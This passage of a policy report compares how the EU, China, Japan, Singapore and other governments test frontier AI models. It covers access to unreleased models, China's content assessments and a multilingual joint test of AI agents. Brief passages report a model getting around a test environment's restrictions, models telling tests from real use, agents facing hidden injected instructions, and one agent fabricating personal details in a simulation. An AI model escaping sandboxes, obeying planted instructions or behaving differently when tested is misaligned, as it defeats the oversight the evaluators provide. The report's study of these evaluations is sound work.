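Access to Anthropic's Mythos offers the best available comparison between legal power and voluntary agreements. The British institute, which has no legal powers, tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the EU had no access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered in May to let the Commission examine its GPT-5.5 model, while Anthropic had held "four to five meetings" with officials without agreeing to anything. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had formally requested access to Mythos, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided the question. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

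In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggested that Anthropic might be choosing the best outside testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute, which had a "proven track record". If he is right, expertise leads to access as well as resulting from it, because developers prefer to share a dangerous model with people who can find something useful and keep the model secure. But the article also reports that Washington opposed wider access to Mythos, so the choice was not entirely Anthropic's.

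The Commission chose to wait for August, when its new powers would begin. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported Regnier as saying that it would then make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed". On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join its programme for early testers. ENISA eventually began testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, after about five months of voluntary talks. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement.

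The British got access to Mythos months earlier by agreement. That access was also easier to lose, and in September Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1. A developer that sells a model in the EU can't lawfully refuse an evaluation there, but it can delay, go to court or keep the model off the European market. Keeping it off the market is a real option if only a few selected partners may use the model. The law therefore seems to guarantee access to products on general sale better than a good relationship with the developer does, though the relationship seems more useful for seeing a model early.

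Access also requires somewhere safe to put the model. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German technology site Heise. In July the Commission adopted an action plan to expand evaluation capacity and set up a regular procedure for access. A month earlier, CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, had argued that the AI Office should be able to test models' hacking skills itself instead of relying on what developers report. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would avoid moving the models but require even more staff.

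### How far a strong law helps a small office

For some tasks, legal power makes up for a lack of people. About 40 officials could send binding questions to more than 30 companies within a month, and the companies had to do most of the work of answering. The law also requires developers to pay for tests and write reports that the British institute would have to request. Only a small number of companies train models at the frontier, so the officials have fewer companies to supervise than if they were responsible for every business that uses AI.

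The AI Office's staff are badly outnumbered when they judge companies' answers. A company such as OpenAI or Google can send far more specialists to a dispute about one test than the AI Office can spare for all its cases. Officials who can't show that a developer's test was poor will find it hard to defend a fine or a recall in court. The threat of a €9 billion fine is therefore weaker than it appears, because the company knows how much evidence the Commission would need.

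Political will may matter as much as numbers. After the July fine against Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Voss is an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, but he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission worked too slowly for such a fast-moving technology. According to the New York Times, von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide in late September whether to regulate more strictly, because they feared the economic cost if other countries didn't follow.

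The Commission rejects the charge that the law exists only on paper, and can point to the August requests and the investigation of two of the largest developers. Its record under the Digital Services Act suggests that it may be active but slow. It opened cases against several large platforms soon after that law took effect. None of the early cases led to a fine within a year, but Christoph thinks they made companies take their duties more seriously. The officials who brought them had years of experience in competition law and more colleagues than the AI Office's staff. Accounts of the AI Office's work up to early December 2026 describe questions and investigations, but no fines or recalls.

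## China: model registration, state laboratories and a late safety institute

China regulated AI services before it had a national body for AI safety. The government issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. A safety institute followed in February 2025, but it had no testers of its own. Several state-backed laboratories test models for dangerous abilities, but the assessment that companies must complete before offering a chatbot to the public mainly covers the content of its answers.

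### From news feeds to chatbots

The 2021 rules cover software that chooses which posts, videos or products people see. Companies must let users switch off personal recommendations. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The 2022 rules require companies to label deepfakes and similar material conspicuously. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that officials already saw risks in powerful future systems, but that their immediate priority was "content security", which meant keeping AI from undermining the party's control of information.

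The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) on 13 July 2023, effective 15 August. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model or use it internally without following them. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register, a requirement that covers most public chatbots. Singer and colleagues note that the final text was milder than the draft and gave equal weight to development and safety.

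Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the registration system. He describes the early approvals as effectively licences. The process later became more like ordinary registration, though companies still spend many hours on the required tests.

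### What a chatbot has to get right

A standards committee, TC260, sets the details of those tests. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or harming the image of the state. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover harm to individuals, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

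The company writes its own questions, or hires someone to do it, and draws random samples from them.

| What the company checks | Minimum number of questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

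Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples allowed. Reviewers find one of the listed risks in 80 of 1,000 answers, so 92% are acceptable, which is above the required 90%. The company must also reach 90% when it repeats this check with a keyword search and with a second AI model that classifies the answers. The chatbot then passes another test by refusing 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), but it fails overall because it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%).

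The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects in a way the authorities accept, and can't pass by making it avoid politics altogether. In this example the company would report that it had only partly met the requirements and explain how it planned to fix the problem.

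The pass marks apply to all subjects together, so a chatbot can do badly on one subject and still pass. The company needs at least 50 questions for each risk involving core values or discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others, including danger to a person's physical or mental health. If 20 of its 2,000 questions are about health, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. The chatbot could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point.

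TC260 also regulates the training data. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. A company that builds its service on another firm's model must choose one that is already registered.

In April 2025 these requirements became a national standard, which took effect that November. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) is officially only "recommended", but regulators refer to such standards when they enforce the rules, according to a guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial site. The guide also gives the same pass marks for refusals.

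### Prohibited answers and dangerous abilities

A chatbot that does well on a test for prohibited content may still be able to help a skilled hacker who gets past its safeguards. Only a test for dangerous abilities, like those the British and American institutes run, would reveal that ability. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", so an official "safety assessment" could refer to either kind of test.

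The 2024 standard requires companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. This was unusually explicit for a technical standard in early 2024. But TC260 put these requirements in the standard's general provisions and gave no questions or pass marks for them. The assessment only has to cover later chapters, so a company could complete it without testing for any of these dangers.

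Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance, has described Chinese regulation of frontier AI similarly. In an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she said it doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' "ethical conduct" and "timely reporting to the government".

### Who has the technical skill

The Cyberspace Administration has the legal power, but other organisations hold much of the technical knowledge. TC260 drafted its standard with dozens of organisations, including the national computer emergency response team, a police research institute, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. This gave officials access to people who build large models, but it also let companies help write the tests they would have to pass.

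The industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs its own safety evaluations and works closely with companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops and tests models, while the separate Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, is the city's version of a safety institute. Singer and colleagues say that evaluations by CAICT, the Beijing Academy and Shanghai AI Laboratory check for problems ranging from answers that harm China's image to instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

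The best public evidence of Chinese skill at testing for dangerous abilities comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's software, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written by the same researchers as the Carnegie paper. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought the results showed Chinese methods moving closer to British and American ones. The AI Frontiers article still judged Chinese work on frontier risks far less mature.

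Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, helped write the Shanghai framework and monitors frontier models itself. In August 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the group's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

People who test for frontier risks have also gained a role in writing standards. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a standards group that first met in March 2026. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the police research institute and two cybersecurity bodies. AI Safety in China reports that at the meeting he asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore whether countries could recognise each other's evaluation results.

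### Official attention to frontier risk

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, an advisory committee of China's science ministry published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Several Chinese scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and that November China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, though not to the separate plan for testing.

The Communist Party went further in July 2024, when it called in a major policy document for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the translation used by the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The party didn't specify in the document which dangers it meant. The passage appears alongside others on threats to public safety, such as pandemics, but the party's official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

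TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework was clearer. The first version, from September 2024, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles, as Reuters reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, carried by Prothom Alo. In October 2025 legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law to say that the state would strengthen monitoring and evaluation of AI risks (AI Safety in China).

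TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee warned that AI was starting to improve itself and that people might lose the ability to predict or control its development. It also called innovation the first priority. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, points out that the framework lists catastrophic risks alongside threats to the state's ideology and even supply problems caused by foreign export controls.

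All three versions are guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that regulators could use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A more practical policy on AI agents, from May 2026, tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and officials have begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

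### A safety institute without its own staff

After Britain and the United States announced their institutes, several Chinese groups hoped to become the national equivalent. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) identified a number of government-linked bodies already doing similar work. These were eventually combined in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its Chinese name includes the word "network" and puts "development" before "safety".

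The association includes Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and CAICT. The people behind it include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Yao has said publicly that AI could eliminate humanity if people do nothing, so at least some of the association's leaders take catastrophic risks seriously.

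Its main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget in June 2025, and AI Frontiers described the same situation that October. The association's website was only in English, and its contact address was at Tsinghua. Fu said the association had government support, and an official from the state planning commission later confirmed this, but its exact relationship with the government remained unclear.

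The association has organised discussions and commitments by companies. In December 2024, before the association launched, 17 Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those that developers around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Companies repeated the commitments under the association's name in July 2025, but DeepSeek was not among them. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had yet fulfilled them.

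In July 2026 the association held a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluating frontier AI and protecting critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). A workshop can help testers compare methods, but it is far less than the oversight system the party called for in 2024.

### Companion chatbots and talks with Washington

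Regulators kept writing rules for particular services, and on 15 July 2026 new ones took effect for AI companions and other services that offer continuous emotional interaction. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version was easier on companies than the draft but stricter about protecting children. Officials exempted tutoring and office software, for example, and dropped a requirement for a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, leaving companies with a looser duty to respond.

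China also began talks on AI with the United States in May 2026. At a summit in September, Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to continue them and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government said it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Neither government agreed to slow AI development, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals to do so as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

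*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that in November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would need testers as well as diplomats. The warning channel would probably need dedicated technical staff too, according to the consultant Paul Triolo in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on.

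### Strict rules, but for what purpose?

In August 2023 China had more enforceable rules written specifically for AI than any Western government. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the White House had only voluntary promises from companies, and Britain had chosen not to legislate. Italy's privacy regulator had blocked ChatGPT for about a month that spring, but it used a general data protection law. Sheehan reports that Chinese regulators delayed several releases, while neither the British nor the American institute is known to have delayed any.

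Those delays had little to do with dangerous abilities. Sheehan says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content. Zou, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, also sees information content as the main concern of the 2023 measures. Making a chatbot give approved answers about history doesn't protect anyone from a cyberattack. But the rules also cover privacy, discrimination and deepfakes that could be used for fraud, and regulators in any democracy would recognize the aim of protecting children from AI companions.

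Sheehan thinks the system could adapt to AI-enabled hacking about as smoothly as any country's could, because regulators already know whom to contact and companies are used to submitting test results. This is plausible for the administrative work, but the testing skills are less transferable, since someone who can recognise a forbidden opinion may be unable to tell whether malware would work. For that testing, the government would have to rely on its cybersecurity agencies and on institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

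### What outsiders can check

The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services but not the assessment reports behind them, so outsiders can't tell how hard a company's test questions were, how often officials repeat the tests, or whether failing a test on anything other than political content has ever stopped a release. They also don't know how much Chinese security agencies test models in secret, or whether developers give state laboratories access before release.

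Chinese models are often easier to examine than American ones because many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their weights. In August 2026, researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the restrictions in a British institute's test environment.

This may become harder. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, most of them related to AI. The draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at carrying out cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying itself, unless it was already public, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Companies would need a licence to export other frontier models, including any trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The draft was open for a month of comment, but companies had to start registering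 exports at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Officials would have to measure the dangerous abilities that the chatbot assessment leaves out in order to apply the ban. The ban would block the export of the models that foreign testers most wanted to see.

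## Smaller institutes and the work they share: Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia

Between 2024 and 2025, seven other governments that lacked Britain's supply of frontier researchers named an AI safety institute (AISI). Like China, most of them used organisations they already had, giving the job to an agency, university or ministry. This was cheaper than starting from nothing and provided staff with testing experience, though seldom with frontier models.

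*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups Japan with Britain and the United States, because all three had set up technical bodies for advanced AI without regulatory powers. It treats Singapore separately, as a country that had repurposed an existing body. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* makes a similar distinction and suggests that new bodies are more flexible, while older ones have established procedures and expertise. The distinction is blurred in practice, since the American institute is part of NIST and the Japanese one is part of a government computing agency.

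### Singapore: a university centre with a second job

Six months before ChatGPT came out, Singapore's government announced a national Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. It had S$50 million to work on subjects such as privacy protection, data sharing and digital identity, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. In May 2024, in the week of an AI summit in Seoul, the government designated the centre as its AI safety institute.

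According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, sets policy and deals with other countries, the university centre leads the research, and the two share the technical work. The S$50 million grant began in October 2022 and also pays for research on other kinds of digital trust, so not all of it goes to AI safety. The centre also aims to train 100 researchers.

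The institute's work includes bringing together research done elsewhere. The Digital Trust Centre lists projects at two universities and a government research agency on subjects such as detecting bias, reducing false answers and preventing image generators from making harmful pictures. Most of the projects are about making AI products reliable, not about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. IMDA has since sought help from FAR.AI, an independent research organisation, with frontier risks (FutureCIO, 2026).

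The institute also tests models itself, using Moonshot, a free Singaporean tool that does some of the same work as Britain's Inspect. The institute specialises in languages and AI agents. It translated local safety tests with Japan, checked with Canada whether AI models mark answers consistently in different languages, and tested with South Korea whether agents leak private data while doing routine office work. In 2026 it held a competition in which people from 14 countries tried to get AI applications to leak data in English and regional languages. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that they found protections inconsistent and often inadequate outside English.

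Singapore has gone further than most countries in helping businesses test what they build on AI models. A government "sandbox" has tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025, and officials plan to certify private testing firms (GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*). In October 2026 IMDA released a kit for testing agents, which companies can use to check whether an agent got the right result, which tools it used, what information it looked at and whether it stayed within its permissions (The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*). These efforts address the ordinary failures that Zoe Porter, in 2023, feared governments would neglect.

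Singapore is in a weaker position on unreleased models. It signed agreements with OpenAI in May 2026, Microsoft in June and Anthropic in October. The OpenAI agreement aims to make the country a centre for applied AI. The Microsoft agreement covers ways to test frontier models and exchange good practice, as Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. Anthropic's includes testing and evaluation, but a company executive said it gives Singapore no priority access before a model's commercial release (The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore*). Singapore's testers can therefore warn the country's banks and hospitals about a model, but they will usually be too late to get a flaw fixed before launch.

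### Japan: a small secretariat for twelve ministries

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, three months after Bletchley. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which works on computer security and technical skills. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part, according to Japan AISI (2026). This gives the institute contacts throughout the government, but it has to serve many departments with few staff.

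In a comparison of AI safety institutes, Japan's Cabinet Office listed 31 staff at the Japanese institute, including people who also held posts at its host agency or at Riken, a national research institute. It listed more than 200 at the British institute, 90 of them experts. The Japanese institute received ¥380 million, about $2.4 million, from a supplementary budget for 2024. That may not be all its money, but the officials described its budget and staff as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of Sompo, an insurance group.

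The government tasked the institute with researching safety standards, studying evaluation methods, and cooperating with institutes abroad (Japan AISI, 2025). Its main products are guides, including one on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and another on how to red-team one. Guides can reach thousands of companies whose systems a staff of thirty could never test, and they suit a country whose AI law relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. Writing them takes knowledge of testing, but ministers can't learn from them whether a particular new model is dangerous.

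In December 2025 a draft government plan called for "immediately" doubling the institute's staff (Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*). After a series of data thefts in 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministries on 26 October to speed up the search for weaknesses in their computer systems, and gave the institute the additional job of supporting them. Eleven days later her government announced a ¥10 billion emergency package. Infobae's *Japón lanzó un plan de emergencia con IA y equipos de élite* (2026) lists about ¥2 billion for using AI to check government systems, ¥4.1 billion for the police and ¥3.8 billion for the Digital Agency, with none set aside for the institute.

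The prime minister's request shows that the government looks to the institute for practical help. But checking a ministry's servers for flaws is different work from evaluating a model, even if staff use AI to do it. Unless the institute grows as planned, one job will take staff away from the other.

### Five other institutes

The other five governments differed on whether to test models or pay others to study them. Some figures below are plans, and the budgets cover different periods.

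| Country | Start | Host | Budget | Staff | Legal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2022; designated May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University, with IMDA | S$50 million from October 2022, for all digital trust research | Not given | Research and testing; IMDA makes policy |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget | 31, some shared; plan to double | Guidance and evaluation methods |
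| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10–20 billion won a year planned | At least 30 planned | Has a basis in the AI Basic Act; not a regulator |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | Not given | Research and advice |
| France | January 2025 | Existing state bodies, coordinated by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat | No separate budget given | Drawn from member bodies | Evaluation and advice |
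| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with universities and other partners | Possibly 200 million rupees to start | Not given | Research and standards |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | Not given | Testing and advice |

South Korea probably comes closest to the British model. Its institute belongs to a large state-funded laboratory and runs its own experiments, including tests of how an agent's safety changes with the size of its underlying model. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a stronger legal basis than the British or American one has, so a new government could not end it just by changing a ministry's plans.

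Canada focuses more on funding research. CIFAR, which also ran the country's 2017 AI strategy, distributes part of the money to academics, while the National Research Council, a federal research body, does work the government asks for. Academics choose questions that interest their field, and a minister who needs an answer about a new model within a week can't easily redirect them.

France formed its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) by linking four existing bodies, without creating a new organisation. They are the state's cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, a unit that helps to regulate digital platforms, and the national measurement laboratory. The laboratory has tested products from medical devices to robots for years, so France, like the United States, began with people experienced in measurement. The arrangement costs little, but its members must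 still carry out their existing duties.

Of these countries, India relies most on organisations outside government. The government plans to coordinate universities, companies and other partners, each working on its own subject, such as detecting fake videos or reducing bias. It wants tests based on Indian data and languages. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that debate about AI in India focused mostly on health, education and farming. Applied research is therefore more useful there than a copy of the British institute, but this approach leaves India without a central team able to examine a frontier model.

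Australia joined the others for a test in February 2025, nine months before it announced an institute of its own. It borrowed researchers from bodies including Data61, the digital arm of its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

### The network agreed in Seoul

Ten countries and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, points out that their statement set no specific goals and only listed what cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research, sharing information and developing tests together. Germany and Italy signed but did not become founding members. Kenya became a founding member although it had no institute. The network first met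 in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. China and India are not members.

CSIS supported the network but warned that every joint project takes up the time of the few officials who understand the subject, and that the G7, the OECD and the United Nations want the same people for their own projects. This matters more to an institute with thirty staff than to one with two hundred.

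In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". In the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers described the change as a new focus on the science of testing and stressed that public trust would help people adopt AI. The American centre, which had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier, hosted the meeting that confirmed the change. The narrower purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

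The network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, published its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers who want to run existing benchmarks. It tells them to write down what they want to measure before they choose a test, to look at the questions by hand, and to check a sample of the automatic marking against human judgement. It also explains that testers need to help a model do its best, because a badly worded instruction can make a capable model look harmless.

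This is good advice for a new institute, which can follow it instead of learning from its own mistakes. But the guidance leaves out red-teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, studies of human uplift, and assessments that need an expert in a field such as biology. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. The members started with the testing that is easiest to standardise and left out the work for which the British institute relies most on its specialists.

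### A joint test of AI agents in nine languages

The network's third joint exercise, announced in July 2025, is the best example of what the smaller institutes can do together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Britain led the tests on hacking, and Singapore led those on fraud and leaks of private information. Testers from eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not.

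For the tests of fraud and leaks, the institutes gathered 156 tasks in English, mostly from public collections, though Kenya wrote ten about fraud. They translated the tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore gave the tasks to two models, unnamed in the report: a large private one and a smaller one that is free to download. Each worked as an agent with simulated tools, such as one for reading files or sending money.

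The tasks were of three kinds. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained hidden instructions, as in the American test of DeepSeek's models. The agent failed if it obeyed those instructions or refused the innocent request. The rest were innocent but risky. For example, if the user asked the agent to send information to someone and two people had that name, the agent was supposed to ask which one.

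The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested ordinary conversation instead of agents, the best results were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and subjects, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry one out when it has tools.

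Low scores don't always mean dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail an innocent task by not knowing how to use a tool. In English, this happened on about 30% of the innocent tasks. With 156 tasks and only one run per language, chance alone could move a score by about eight points in either direction, so the difference between the two models is more convincing than most of the differences between languages. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models.

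The institutes mainly wanted to learn about testing, and they learned more about that than about the models. They had two other AI models judge the agents' behaviour and compared the verdicts with those of people who spoke each language. One model disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, usually because the model was too lenient. In one case, neither model flagged moving money out of stolen accounts as a problem. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so automatic marking is least reliable for institutes that work in these languages, even though small institutes have the most to gain from it.

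Translation was harder than the testers expected. If a person's name was changed in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, the agent failed because the names didn't match. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One made up false personal details for an official application while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly". The testers could not tell whether it would have refused in a real setting or was using the simulation as an excuse, and they recommended more realistic tools.

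Britain has more specialists than the other members, but it could not easily have done this work alone, because the exercise needed people who could judge whether an answer in Telugu or Kiswahili was safe. The members also tried out each other's ideas. French testers rewrote the instructions for the AI judges, and South Korean testers repeated the tests on six other models. They found that larger models were usually safer, with one exception they couldn't explain.

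### The International AI Safety Report

Before the Seoul summit, Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version of the scientific report promised at Bletchley. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which followed in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the content. The British institute provides the secretariat.

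The writers review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well people can reduce them. They don't run tests for the report, and they aren't allowed to recommend policies. That ban helps explain how countries that disagree as much as China and the United States could both nominate experts in 2025. It also means a minister can learn from the report that a safeguard is unreliable, but not whether to require a better one. The ban doesn't keep politics out entirely, because choosing which risks deserve a chapter is a judgement about what matters.

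The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It had more than 100 contributors and focused more narrowly on emerging risks from frontier AI. Because a yearly report was hard to keep current, the team had also issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025. One of the second edition's more worrying findings was that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release test results less reliable. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

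The report is probably the most useful result of the Bletchley summit for a government with few specialists. An official in Nairobi or Santiago can read the same summary of the evidence as one in London, for free. But the report covers research that is already public and describes AI in general, so an official can't learn from it whether the model a local bank started using last week resists fraud.

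### A scientific panel at the United Nations

The Bengio report began with a summit of 28 countries, so most countries had no part in commissioning it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a body with wider backing, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. They write a yearly report that must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

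The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach. The panel has more legitimacy outside rich countries than the Bengio report, but the two do similar work and compete for the same experts' time. The panel has no laboratory and no right to see companies' models. Its first report was due at a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026.

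### How far pooling can replace a country's own experts

Institutes can share most of what they know about testing. Moonshot and Inspect are free, as are the network's guidance and many of the test questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice that several members wrote for the others that year. The French institute, which knew the problem of scarce time, computing power and experts well, wrote about how to test under those limits. It recommended first asking who will use the result and which finding would change their decision, then running a quick test and investigating further only if that test gives a reason to.

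The institutes can share less about what they find. Canada's institute argued in the same series for as much openness as possible, but made exceptions for test questions on weapons and hacking and for methods of getting around safeguards. These exceptions are sensible, but they cover the dangers that most concern the larger institutes. A country without cleared staff and secure computers can't receive the details, so it has to rely on another government's account of the results.

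Access to unreleased models is the hardest thing to share. An institute gets it through an agreement with a developer, and the Seoul statement has no provision for one member to pass a model to another. Governments planned at Bletchley to share results, but Britain and the United States alone carried out the fullest published pre-release tests, those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In 2024, some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. If developers choose on that basis, a small institute can't get early access by joining a network.

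The American government may also limit what its partners see, as it reportedly tried to do with the British institute in September 2026. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reported the following month that Britain had kept its early access. Singapore or Kenya would have had much less to bargain with.

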